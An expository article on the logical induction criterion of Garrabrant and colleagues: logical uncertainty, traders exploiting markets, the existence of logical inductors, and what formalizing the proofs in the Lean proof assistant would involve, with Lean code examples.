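# Logical induction and what it would take to check its proofs by machine

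## Probabilities for unproved mathematics, and proofs a machine can check

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor set it out in *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper of about 130 pages from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the safety of advanced AI. The paper gives a criterion for judging such probabilities, an algorithm that meets it, and several dozen theorems about any reasoner that meets it. The proofs are written for human readers. To check them with a proof assistant, software that checks each inference mechanically, someone would have to rewrite every definition and argument in a formal language.

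### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an observer who knows exactly which program a computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two different reasons. If the input came from a coin toss that nobody saw, the uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, the observer has all the information needed but has not done the computation. This is logical uncertainty, and thinking alone can reduce it.

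Some calculations are too long to carry out, but people can still assign probabilities to their results. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. People asked for this digit will give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random. Mathematicians can make finer estimates of this kind, such as using the prime number theorem to estimate the probability that a large number N is prime as about 1/ln N before testing it for any divisors. For a number of a hundred digits, that is roughly 1 in 230.

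Ordinary probability theory has no room for such numbers. Its rules for sentences go by the name of coherence, and in Yuan's version there are three. A sentence that is true by logic alone gets probability 1. Equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. And for any two sentences φ and ψ,

P(ψ) = P(ψ and φ) + P(ψ and not φ).

A coherent reasoner is at least as sure of every consequence as of its premise. If φ implies ψ, then "ψ and φ" is equivalent to φ, so P(ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ and not φ), which is at least P(φ) because probabilities are never negative. Now suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Given the axioms of arithmetic, 1 + 1 = 2 implies this, so the reasoner has to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. Later proposals, such as Ian Hacking's in 1967, suspended the inequality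 until the reasoner had proved the implication, but this left open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended coherence by arguing that a bookie can offer an incoherent reasoner a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses the reasoner money however things turn out. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for mathematics, because a bookie who knows one logical fact that the reasoner lacks can construct one. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but limit the bookie to strategies that a fast program can generate. Roughly, none of these strategies may earn unlimited profit at limited risk by trading at the reasoner's probabilities.

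### Theories, programs and running times

A formal theory is a set of axioms in a language with an exact grammar, together with rules for deriving further sentences. A theorem is a sentence that the rules yield from the axioms in finitely many steps. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe addition and multiplication of whole numbers and allow proof by induction. A sentence is independent of a theory if neither it nor its negation is a theorem. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that theories like Peano arithmetic, if consistent, have independent sentences.

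A coherent reasoner who is certain of a theory's axioms can be uncertain only about independent sentences, which the theory neither proves nor refutes. This follows from a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman: a coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 is equivalent to a probability distribution over the theory's models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. Every theorem holds in every model, so every theorem must also have probability 1. A coherent reasoner who is certain of Peano arithmetic can therefore be uncertain whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, which is independent of it, but must be certain of every digit of pi.

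A function is computable if some program gives the right output for every input, with as much time and memory as it needs. The usual mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, a finite table of instructions that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the size of the input. Garrabrant and colleagues state this limit in terms of days, so a polynomial-time process may take n² or n⁵ steps on day n, but not 2ⁿ.

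Most of the theorems in "Logical Induction" concern theories that can represent computable functions. For each computable function f, such a theory has a formula that describes f, and it proves the value of f(n) for each n. The theory can therefore express claims about programs as sentences. Writing "f(3) is greater than 4" requires only the definition of f, however long f would take to run, so a reasoner can easily write sentences faster than it can settle them.

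### Seventeen demands on a reasoner

Researchers had no agreed test for a solution to the problem of logical uncertainty, so they listed properties that a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these properties from the literature.

| No. | Desideratum | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program computes the probabilities and refines them over time |
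| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The probabilities approach values that obey the coherence rules |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Claims known to exclude each other get probabilities summing to at most 1, even before either is settled |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Lacking better information, the reasoner goes by how often similar claims are true |
| 5 | Calibration | About 30% of the claims given probability 30% are true |
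| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No extreme probability without a proof or disproof |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list keeps a probability above 0 |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | Given enough time, the reasoner predicts sequences as well as Ray Solomonoff's ideal, uncomputable predictor, up to a constant |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities exist and roughly obey Bayes' theorem |
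| 10 | Introspection | A reasoner who knows something knows that she knows it |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects her later beliefs to be more accurate |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in "for every x, ψ(x)" approaches certainty as the examples seen approach all examples |
| 14 | Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use |
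| 15 | Decision rationality | The reasoner can direct its effort to claims that matter for a decision |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers to questions such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory gains credit for explaining facts already known |

The algorithm satisfies the first twelve. Its designers built it to meet only 1 and 12, then proved that 2 to 11 follow, which is their main reason for thinking that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. In the announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Soares recalls that the group had simple algorithms for learning logical relations between claims (such as that a program cannot output both 3 and 4) and others for learning statistical regularities like those in the digits of pi, but the two kinds seemed incompatible. Garrabrant found the criterion while working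 on the narrower problem of combining them.

No algorithm could satisfy the whole list, because desiderata 1, 2 and 13 cannot all hold together. The conflict is easiest to see if ψ in desideratum 13 may contain phrases like "for every" and "there is". Suppose the limiting probabilities are coherent and correct about all simple sums and products. If every instance of "for every x, ψ(x)" is true and has probability 1, then by desideratum 13 the general statement also has probability 1. If some instance is false and has probability 0, then by coherence the general statement has probability 0. Repeating this step for longer and longer sentences shows that every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0. But a formula of arithmetic can describe the limit of any computable sequence of probabilities, so if a program produced these probabilities, some formula would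 define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski had found a sharper obstacle at a MIRI workshop in 2013, which MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarizes. Their result assumes some plausible coherence properties and growing confidence in true general statements, but only the simplest ones, whose instances a program can check one at a time. Computable probabilities that meet these conditions must, in the limit, become arbitrarily low for some short true statements of the form "for every x there is a y". Garrabrant and colleagues gave up desideratum 13, so their reasoner can stay unsure forever about a true general statement that the theory cannot prove.

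The algorithm also fails numbers 14 and 15, because it is very slow and cannot choose what to think about. The authors say it is unclear whether the algorithm meets 16 and 17. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a reasoner would probably have had sensible beliefs about what would follow if the theorem were false, but no theorem guarantees this. The algorithm gets new hypotheses only by brute force, running through every polynomial-time method of spotting patterns.

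"Logical Induction" describes logical inductors as "not intended for practical use". It compares the algorithm to Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run but which has the same basic design as practical methods that pool the advice of many experts. The guarantees hold only in the limit, or with errors that vanish at no stated speed. This is unavoidable for the guarantee that the probability of each theorem tends to 1. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence φ and each margin ε, a deadline after which φ has probability above 1 − ε if it is a theorem. One could then decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and one for a margin ε and a day past its deadline on which the probability is still at most 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting probability is below 1 (desideratum 6), so the second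 search succeeds. But no program can decide theoremhood for a theory of this strength. A formal version of the guarantee must therefore be stated as a limit, with no general, computable deadline.

### Why alignment researchers took an interest

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted tools for proving things about AI systems that reason about computer programs, their own beliefs and their own effects on the world. Practical systems will rely on approximations, and they expect these systems to be easier to make reliable if designers can relate the approximations to an ideal algorithm that is known to behave well. Formal logic handles self-reference badly and probability theory cannot express logical uncertainty, so neither supplied that ideal. MIRI's announcement describes a more concrete use, in an AI system that learns what a person wants by watching her play chess. If the system models people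 as perfect reasoners, it will conclude from a losing move that she wanted to lose. If it models her as someone who has not worked out all the consequences of her beliefs, it can interpret the move as a mistake.

A month later, MIRI (2016), answering questions from the public, described the result as serious progress on two, maybe three, of the five large open problems it had named the year before. It also reported that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thought the paper important, while research advisers to the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, thought logical uncertainty unlikely to matter for safety. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains a grant of $3.75 million over three years largely by a "very positive review" of logical induction from an outstanding machine learning researcher. The funder was still sceptical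 of the value of MIRI's research because of the balance of its advisers' opinions. These judgements concerned the theory's importance, which a machine check of the proofs would not settle.

In 2017 the same five authors published a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. It lists only the twelve desiderata that the algorithm meets. It leaves out the proofs for lack of space and refers readers to the long 2016 paper, which anyone checking the proofs has to use.

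### What a proof assistant does

In "Logical Induction", Garrabrant and colleagues use machine-checked proofs as an illustration. They imagine a community of mathematicians who submit such proofs to an official database, and a reasoner who tries to guess what the database will contain next.

The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Lean is also a programming language. In most programming languages, a type is a label such as "whole number", and a type checker makes sure that a program declared to return a whole number does return one. In Lean, as *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains in its introduction for newcomers, a mathematical statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. Lean therefore checks the proof by type-checking the program.

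The earlier argument about premises and consequences relied on the fact that, for numbers a, b and c, if b = a + c and c is not negative, then a is at most b. In Lean it looks like this.

```lean
theorem consequence_at_least (a b c : ℚ)
    (h : b = a + c) (hc : 0 ≤ c) : a ≤ b := by
  linarith
```

Here a, b and c are rational numbers standing for P(φ), P(ψ) and P(ψ and not φ). The labels h and hc name the two hypotheses, and the claim follows the last colon before ":=". The proof is the single word "linarith", a tactic (a command that searches for a proof) that combines linear inequalities. Without hc the tactic fails, because the claim is false when c is −1. A human reader assumes almost without noticing that probabilities are never negative, but in Lean this has to be written out.

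The tactic produces a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof against the statement. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy, and *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) stresses that its code is short enough for people to audit. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. The rational numbers, the facts about their order and the tactic itself come from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics maintained by volunteers. Anyone mechanizing a theory must first build whatever it needs that the library lacks.

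Lean will also accept a statement with no proof. A user can declare it as an axiom or write "sorry" in place of the proof, which produces a warning but lets the work continue. Both are useful in a draft, but any theorem that relies on them still depends on the missing proof. Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends, including unfinished proofs. For *A log-concavity criterion for finite nonnegative linearization* (2026), a mathematics paper with Lean proofs, that audit allows only Lean's three standard axioms: equivalent statements are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and elements that a relation identifies become equal in the quotient. A result from another paper can instead be included as a hypothesis, so that readers can see the assumption in the theorem's statement. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic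 Loss* (2026) does this where its formal deductions need a cited comparison that has no Lean proof, so the theorem reads "if the cited result holds, then ...".

A proof on paper counts as rigorous if a competent reader could fill in every gap, so the 2016 proofs can be rigorous and still contain slips. In the proof about learning pseudorandom frequencies, Garrabrant and colleagues call a certain sum "bounded" just after showing that it is infinite, but anyone following the argument can correct the word. When MIRI announced the paper, it conceded that there were "undoubtedly still a number of bugs" and asked readers to report errors. Other gaps are larger. In the proof that probabilities converge, Garrabrant and colleagues justify a trader's running time by observing that its 3n + 2 defining equations can be written down in polynomial time. That is convincing to a reader, but a proof assistant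 needs a definition of running time and a derivation of the bound from it.

A mechanized proof has no such gaps, though it may not be the proof in the paper. Some of the Lean proofs for *A log-concavity criterion for finite nonnegative linearization* reach the same statements by another route, so they confirm the theorems but not the written arguments. The formal statements can also differ in form from the written ones. Those for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* give explicit constants where the text uses O-notation, which omits constant factors. AI agents wrote that paper's Lean code, and its human author checked the main definitions and statements. A person is still needed for that check because the kernel verifies only that a proof fits a formal statement, not that the statement has its intended meaning.

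## The criterion: no efficient trader can beat the market

The logical induction criterion is built from a series of smaller definitions, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe as the parts of a stock market. A share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at prices equal to its probabilities. If it gives φ a probability of 0.75, anyone can buy a share of φ from it, or sell it one, for 75 cents.

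### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

Let S be the set of all sentences in the language. A pricing is a computable function that assigns each sentence a rational number from 0 to 1:

P : S → ℚ ∩ [0, 1]

A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, ..., one for each day. Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n, which is also the probability the reasoner gives φ that day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column a day. This format separates what the reasoner already knows from what she could still work out.

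The reasoner's evidence comes from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences in which each set contains the one before:

D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ ...

In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The definition does not require the sentences to be provable or true, so a process that lists falsehoods also qualifies.

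A world is a function W that gives every sentence the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). It is propositionally consistent if it respects the logical connectives:

W(not φ) = 1 − W(φ)

W(φ and ψ) = min(W(φ), W(ψ))

W(φ or ψ) = max(W(φ), W(ψ))

PC(Dₙ) is the set of propositionally consistent worlds that make every sentence in Dₙ true. These are the plausible worlds of day n.

Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. The rules cover only the logical connectives, so a world may make "1+1=2" false until the deductive process lists that sentence or others that imply it by propositional logic. Garrabrant and colleagues use this weak kind of consistency because a limited reasoner can check it. A truth table shows whether given truth values for finitely many sentences are compatible with Dₙ, but no program can decide in general whether they are compatible with Peano arithmetic.

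### Orders written as formulas

A trader in this market submits a formula that gives the size of its order at every possible price, and the reasoner can study the formula before setting the day's prices. In an ordinary market, traders see a price before deciding how much to buy.

The permitted formulas are the expressible features. The simplest are rational numbers and price(φ, i), which stands for the price of φ on day i. From any two features ξ and ζ, a trader can build

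ξ + ζ,  ξ · ζ,  max(ξ, ζ)  and  1 / max(1, ξ).

The rank of a feature is the latest day whose prices it uses. For instance, max(0, price(φ, 6) − price(ψ, 7)) has rank 7. If φ costs 0.5 on day 6 and ψ costs 0.2 on day 7, the feature's value is 0.3. If ψ cost more on day 7 than φ did on day 6, the value would be 0.

Subtraction comes from multiplying by −1, and min(ξ, ζ) is −max(−ξ, −ζ). The last operation is a safe form of division, whose denominator never falls below 1. It gives ordinary division by any feature ζ that always stays above some fixed ε > 0, since ξ/ζ then equals (1/ε) · ξ / max(1, ζ/ε).

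A trading strategy for day n has the form

T = c + ξ₁φ₁ + ... + ξₖφₖ,

where φ₁, ..., φₖ are sentences and ξ₁, ..., ξₖ are expressible features of rank at most n. The trader buys ξ₁ shares of φ₁, and so on; a negative amount is a sale. The cash term c records the payment:

c = −(ξ₁ · price(φ₁, n) + ... + ξₖ · price(φₖ, n)).

Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys 3 shares of φ and sells 2 of ψ. The purchase costs $1.20 and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the trade is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. Replacing each sentence with its truth value in a world (1 if true, 0 if false) gives the trade's value in that world. The trade is worth $2.40 if only φ is true and −$2.60 if only ψ is. Like every trade, it is worth zero at the day's prices, because those are the prices at which the trader buys and sells.

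A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃, ..., one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out the formula for Tₙ in a number of steps polynomial in n. The program doesn't have to evaluate the formula within that limit, so it never has to read the market's prices, which may be fractions with enormous numerators and denominators.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it has convenient closure properties. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would rule out some traders, so less capable but faster reasoners could meet the criterion. In the shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call the polynomial bound "not crucial to the definition", although any formal version needs some bound.

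### When a trader exploits a market

Write Tᵢ(P) for the strategy Tᵢ with the market's actual prices filled in. The trader's net worth on day n, judged by a world W, is W(T₁(P) + ... + Tₙ(P)). This counts all the cash paid and received so far and values every share at $1 or nothing, depending on W. Now collect these values over all days, using on each day only the worlds plausible on that day:

{ W(T₁(P) + ... + Tₙ(P)) : n ≥ 1 and W in PC(Dₙ) }

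The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor over the deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to D.

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. After n days the trader has paid $0.50 × n and holds n shares, so the trader's net worth is +$0.50 × n in worlds where the sentence is true and −$0.50 × n in worlds where it is false. If the deductive process first lists "1+1=2" on day 10, the lowest plausible net worth is −$4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, only worlds where the sentence is true remain plausible, and the net worth in those worlds is $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. The set of plausible net worths across all days is bounded below but not above, so the trader exploits the market.

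If the process never settled the sentence, the same purchases would not count as exploitation, because the possible loss would grow without limit along with the possible gain.

A trader can also exploit a market without owning a share of a sentence that gets proved. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two sentences, φ and ψ, where Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. For example, φ could be "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and ψ "a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic eventually finds one". A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents each and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5.

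| | Value of −5 + 10φ + 10ψ | Plausible once the process lists "φ or ψ"? |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | $15 | Yes |
| Only φ true | $5 | Yes |
| Only ψ true | $5 | Yes |
| Neither true | −$5 | No |

Once the process lists "φ or ψ", the portfolio is worth at least $5 in every plausible world, although neither sentence will ever pay out. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market.

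Under this definition, a trader can exploit a market without a guaranteed profit. Suppose a market prices an undecidable sentence at $1 every day, and a trader sells one share a day. In worlds where the sentence is true, the trader owes $1 on each share and breaks even. In worlds where it is false, the trader is n dollars ahead after n days. Both kinds of world stay plausible forever, so the trader's net worth is bounded below by 0 and has no upper bound, which counts as exploitation. A logical inductor therefore cannot stay certain of a sentence that the deductive process never settles, even if the sentence is true.

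Another strategy from Garrabrant and colleagues compares φ with "not not φ", which has the same truth value in every plausible world. If their prices differ by δ, the trader buys δ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells δ shares of the more expensive one. With φ at 40 cents and "not not φ" at 55 cents, δ is 0.15 and the trader gains 0.15 × 0.15 = $0.0225 with no risk. A trader who does this daily has a net worth of δ₁² + δ₂² + ... + δₙ² after n days in every plausible world. If the market can't be exploited, this sum stays bounded, so the gap between the two prices has to shrink to zero. Most of the theorems about logical inductors have proofs of this type, which show that some trader could profit indefinitely if the market failed to learn a pattern.

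### Why orders must be continuous

Every operation allowed in an expressible feature is continuous, so a small change in prices makes only a small change in an order. This rules out some natural strategies, such as buying one share when the price is below 0.5 and selling one otherwise.

Such a trader could profit from a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. Theories that can represent computable functions contain sentences like this. If the price is 49 cents, χ is true and the trader has bought it, gaining 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, χ is false and the trader has sold it, gaining 50 cents. The reasoner loses at least 50 cents at every other price too. The trader could wait for the deductive process to settle χ and then do the same with a new sentence about a later day's price, never having more than 50 cents at risk. If the criterion allowed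 traders like this, no computable market could satisfy it.

A continuous version of the strategy places the order

max(−1, min(1, 100 · (1/2 − price(χ, n)))).

The trader buys a full share at 49 cents or less and sells a full share at 51 cents or more. Between those prices, its order changes steadily from buying to selling and is zero at 50 cents, so the reasoner can set that price and lose nothing. More generally, a continuous order that buys at one price and sells at another must be zero at some price between them. If the trader buys at every price, the reasoner can set the price at $1, and if it sells at every price, the reasoner can set the price at $0. Neither price leaves the trader room for profit. If a trader orders shares in many sentences at once, and each order depends on the prices of all the sentences, finding suitable prices takes a fixed-point theorem instead of this argument.

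Garrabrant and colleagues compare the continuity restriction to letting traders see prices only with finite precision. The restriction is also why division takes an odd form, since ordinary 1/x jumps at zero. Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0 gives the function a value there but does not make it continuous.

### Choices that a proof assistant forces

Garrabrant and colleagues define a feature as a function that some algebraic expression describes, and leave the notation to an appendix. On paper, "feature" can refer to either the function or the expression, but in Lean the two have different types. Although functions are easier to reason about, a trader's program can only output expressions, and the algorithm for a logical inductor has to read them. One solution is to define the expressions as data and add a function that evaluates them.

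```lean
inductive Feature (S : Type) where
  | price (φ : S) (day : ℕ)
  | const (q : ℚ)
  | add (a b : Feature S)
  | mul (a b : Feature S)
  | larger (a b : Feature S)
  | safeInv (a : Feature S)

def Feature.eval {S : Type} (P : ℕ → S → ℚ) : Feature S → ℚ
  | .price φ day => P day φ
  | .const q => q
  | .add a b => a.eval P + b.eval P
  | .mul a b => a.eval P * b.eval P
  | .larger a b => max (a.eval P) (b.eval P)
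  | .safeInv a => 1 / max 1 (a.eval P)
```

The first definition lists the six ways to build an expression over a type S of sentences. The second takes a table of prices P and computes the expression's value. We can then prove, case by case, that this value depends continuously on P.

Different expressions can describe the same function, which matters when computing the support of a strategy. Garrabrant and colleagues define the support as the set of sentences whose coefficient is not the zero function. To compute it, they search the written strategy for every sentence that occurs in it. If the coefficient of φ is price(φ, 5) − price(φ, 5), the search finds φ even though the definition excludes it. This is harmless, since the algorithm only needs some finite set that includes every sentence traded. But nobody could prove in Lean that the two sets are equal, so it would be simpler to define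 the support as the set that the search finds.

The length of an expression matters too, because a trader has limited time to write it. The notation in the paper's appendix lets a trader name intermediate results, as in

v₁ := price(φ, 7) + price(ψ, 4)

v₂ := v₁ · v₁

v₃ := v₂ · v₂

and so on. Each new line squares the result before it, so with names k lines are enough. The Lean type above has no names, and the same value written out in full contains 2ᵏ⁻¹ copies of v₁. It describes the right functions, but some traders who finish in polynomial time with the paper's notation could not do so with this one. Many of the paper's traders refer back to their own earlier trades and depend on such abbreviations. A faithful version would represent a feature as a list of definitions, each of which may use the ones before it.

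Prices raise a similar problem. A program can store and compare rational numbers exactly, so the paper requires a market to have rational prices. But suppose a trader's order for φ is 1/2 − p², where p is the price. The trader buys when p is below 1/√2, sells when p is above it, and abstains only at 1/√2 itself, which is irrational. The existence proof therefore has to find a real price first and then choose a rational one near it. At a price of 0.707, for example, the trader buys about 0.00015 shares and can gain at most 0.00005 dollars. A Lean formalization would need an evaluation function for both real and rational prices, and a proof that the two versions agree on rational prices.

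Sentences need a decision as well. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each first-order sentence as a combination of atoms, which they call prime sentences. An atom is either a basic claim about particular terms, such as "1+1=2", or a whole sentence that begins with "there is". They read "for every x" as shorthand for "there is no x such that not". Their example is

((1+1=2) and (for every x, x > 0)) implies (there is a y such that, for every z, 7 > 1+1 implies y+z > 2).

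This has three atoms: "1+1=2", "there is an x such that not x > 0", and the entire clause that begins "there is a y". The claim 7 > 1+1 is not an atom of this sentence, because it lies inside a quantifier. A plausible world can make "for every x, ψ(x)" true and "ψ(3)" false until the deductive process lists the logical axiom that connects them, so the process must include the axioms of first-order logic among its theorems. Mathlib's type of first-order formulas takes "for every" as basic and defines "there is" from it, which is the reverse of what the paper does. Anyone building on Mathlib would get slightly different atoms and would have to adjust the definitions to match.

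Worlds can also be defined without mentioning atoms. Doty (2026), in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, does this for a simpler theory checked in Isabelle, a betting market in which nothing changes over time. Doty replaces worlds with "possibility functions", which make every theorem of the underlying logic true and a contradiction false, make ψ true whenever φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true, and make at least one of φ and "not φ" true. The definition works for any system that satisfies the axioms of classical logic. Doty's prices can be any real numbers, because the proofs don't require them to lie between 0 and 1.

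The same approach would work for logical induction, provided that "theorem of the underlying logic" covered only propositional tautologies. If it covered all theorems of first-order logic, "for every x, ψ(x)" would imply "ψ(3)" in every world from the first day, and the theory would lose the gradual discovery of logical facts that it is meant to describe. The algorithm would also fail, because it uses truth tables to find the plausible worlds, and no program can decide which first-order sentences are logically valid.

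The definitions of pricing, market and deductive process all use the word "computable". A market must be computable as a whole, meaning that one program takes n and φ and returns Pₙ(φ). Proving that each day's pricing is computable would not be enough. A pricing with only finitely many nonzero prices is always computable, since a program can store them in a table, so a sequence of such pricings would pass this weaker test even if no single program could generate the whole sequence.

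A market could be defined as any function from days and sentences to prices, with computability added as a hypothesis in the theorems that use it. This would make clear what each proof needs. Garrabrant and colleagues already define exploitation for arbitrary sequences of prices. The trader who forces the prices of φ and "not not φ" together works against any market, computable or not, because its program writes formulas and never calculates a price. The argument for the trader who bets on χ uses the market's computability to show that the theory can eventually prove what the price of χ was. In the theorem that logical inductors exist, however, computability is part of the conclusion, and the theorem would be much weaker without it.

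"Computable" has two senses in Lean. Lean requires the label "noncomputable" on a definition that its compiler cannot turn into a program. Mathlib has a predicate, Computable, for functions that satisfy the mathematical definition of computability. A definition can run in Lean even if no one has proved that it satisfies Mathlib's predicate.

### When the deductive process contradicts itself

Suppose a deductive process lists "1+1=2" on day 3 and "not 1+1=2" on day 5. No world can make both true, so PC(Dₙ) is empty from day 5 on, and the set of net worths contains values only from the first four days. In those four days a trader trades only a finite number k of sentences. A world affects the trader's net worth only through the truth values of those sentences, so there are at most 2ᵏ values for each day. The set is therefore finite and bounded above, so the trader does not exploit the market.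 Since this holds for any trader and any prices, every market satisfies the criterion, even one that prices every sentence at 0 forever.

The contradiction can be less obvious. If no propositionally consistent world makes all the listed sentences true, then by the compactness theorem of propositional logic, no such world makes some finite subset of them true. Some Dₙ contains that subset, so no plausible worlds remain by day n.

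Garrabrant and colleagues' main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. This holds even if the process is inconsistent, because any computable market is then a logical inductor. But their proof uses a subroutine, Budgeter, that multiplies each trade by the smallest of a set of factors, one for each plausible world. When no worlds remain, the set is empty and has no smallest member. Mathematicians often take the greatest lower bound of an empty set to be +∞, but multiplying a trade by infinity makes no sense. Mathlib's convention for real numbers makes it 0, which would cancel the trade. A Lean proof could rely on that convention, but it would be clearer to treat the inconsistent case separately, where the argument about finite sets proves the theorem immediately.

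The theorems about how logical inductors behave require consistency. With the process above, a market that prices "1+1=2" at 0 on odd days and 1 on even days satisfies the criterion, yet its prices never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming once, at the start of their section on properties, that the theory is consistent. In Lean, each theorem that depends on this assumption would have to include it as a hypothesis, for example that PC(Dₙ) is never empty. For Peano arithmetic, a user could prove the hypothesis. Lean's natural numbers satisfy the axioms, so the assignment that marks a sentence true when it holds for those numbers is plausible every day.

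Doty faced the same issue, because the minimum payoff of a set of bets exists only if there is some possible outcome in which to evaluate them. Doty therefore defines it only for logics assumed to be consistent. The definition describes the minimum payoff as "the" number with a certain property, and a separate proof shows that exactly one such number exists.

### Markets without classical logic

All these versions assume that a world makes each sentence either true or false. Traders may bet on any Boolean combination of sentences, and truth tables determine what those bets are worth. If φ costs 50 cents and "not φ" costs 45 cents, a trader can buy a share of each for 95 cents and hold $1 in every plausible world. The prices of φ and "not φ" must therefore approach a total of $1, but only because the definition of a world guarantees that exactly one of them pays. *Market Logic II*, the second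 part of an online essay, points out that the usual Dutch book argument for this rule assumes that the bet is certain to be resolved as true or false. An intuitionist has no reason to grant that assumption, because intuitionists do not accept that every statement is either true or false.

The essay opens with the complaint that logical induction offers no evidence for classical logic or classical probability, because it assumes both. It reports that Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, in which the prices of φ and "not φ" need not add up to $1. Assuming "φ or not φ" in that version restores the classical probabilities.

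The essay instead bases its logic on the exchanges that a market maker can offer without risk, in a market that trades goods of any kind at prices from 0 to $1. One good implies another if the second is always worth at least as much as the first. A dollar represents "true" because no good is ever worth more. Someone who sells a share of G short, promising to supply it later, must set aside $1 as security. The resulting position is worth $1 minus the price of G and represents "not G". Negating twice gives G again, as in classical logic.

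"Or" and "and" each come in two forms. In one pair, "G or H" pays out the more valuable of the two goods, and "G and H" pays out the less valuable. If G costs 30 cents, "not G" costs 70 cents. "G or not G" is then worth 70 cents and "G and not G" is worth 30 cents, whereas classical logic would make them worth $1 and nothing.

The other pair uses sums. "G or H" is worth the sum of the two prices, capped at $1, and "G and H" is worth any amount by which the sum exceeds $1. With this pair, "G or not G" is worth exactly $1 and "G and not G" is worth $0, but "G or G" is worth 60 cents, twice as much as G. If every price is $0 or $1, both pairs agree with the ordinary truth tables.

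*Market Logic II* interprets the result as a logic of vagueness, suited to ideas that nobody has yet made precise. It is a sketch and gives no algorithm or counterpart to the theorem that logical inductors exist. In a formal version of the theory, one could try out such a logic by replacing the definition of a world, for example by letting sentences take any value between 0 and 1. The proof that logical inductors are computable would then need a new argument, because it checks plausible worlds one at a time, and even a single sentence could take infinitely many values.

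## Setting prices that one trader cannot beat

A logical inductor must set prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues first solve this problem for a single trader. After reading the trader's orders for the day, the reasoner needs prices at which those orders make no money in any world. The Fixed Point Lemma guarantees that such prices exist, and a program called MarketMaker finds rational-number prices at which the orders make at most a tiny profit.

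### Prices that follow the orders

Suppose the trader trades only one sentence, φ, and orders x(p) shares when the price is p. Consider a rule that raises the price by the number of shares the trader buys, or lowers it by the number the trader sells, but never past 0 or 1:

fix(p) = max(0, min(1, p + x(p))).

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that it is odd to add shares to prices. Only the prices that the rule leaves unchanged matter. If fix(p) = p, the trader orders nothing, buys at a price of $1, or sells at a price of $0. The trader cannot profit in any of these cases, because a share never pays more than $1 and selling one for $0 brings in no money.

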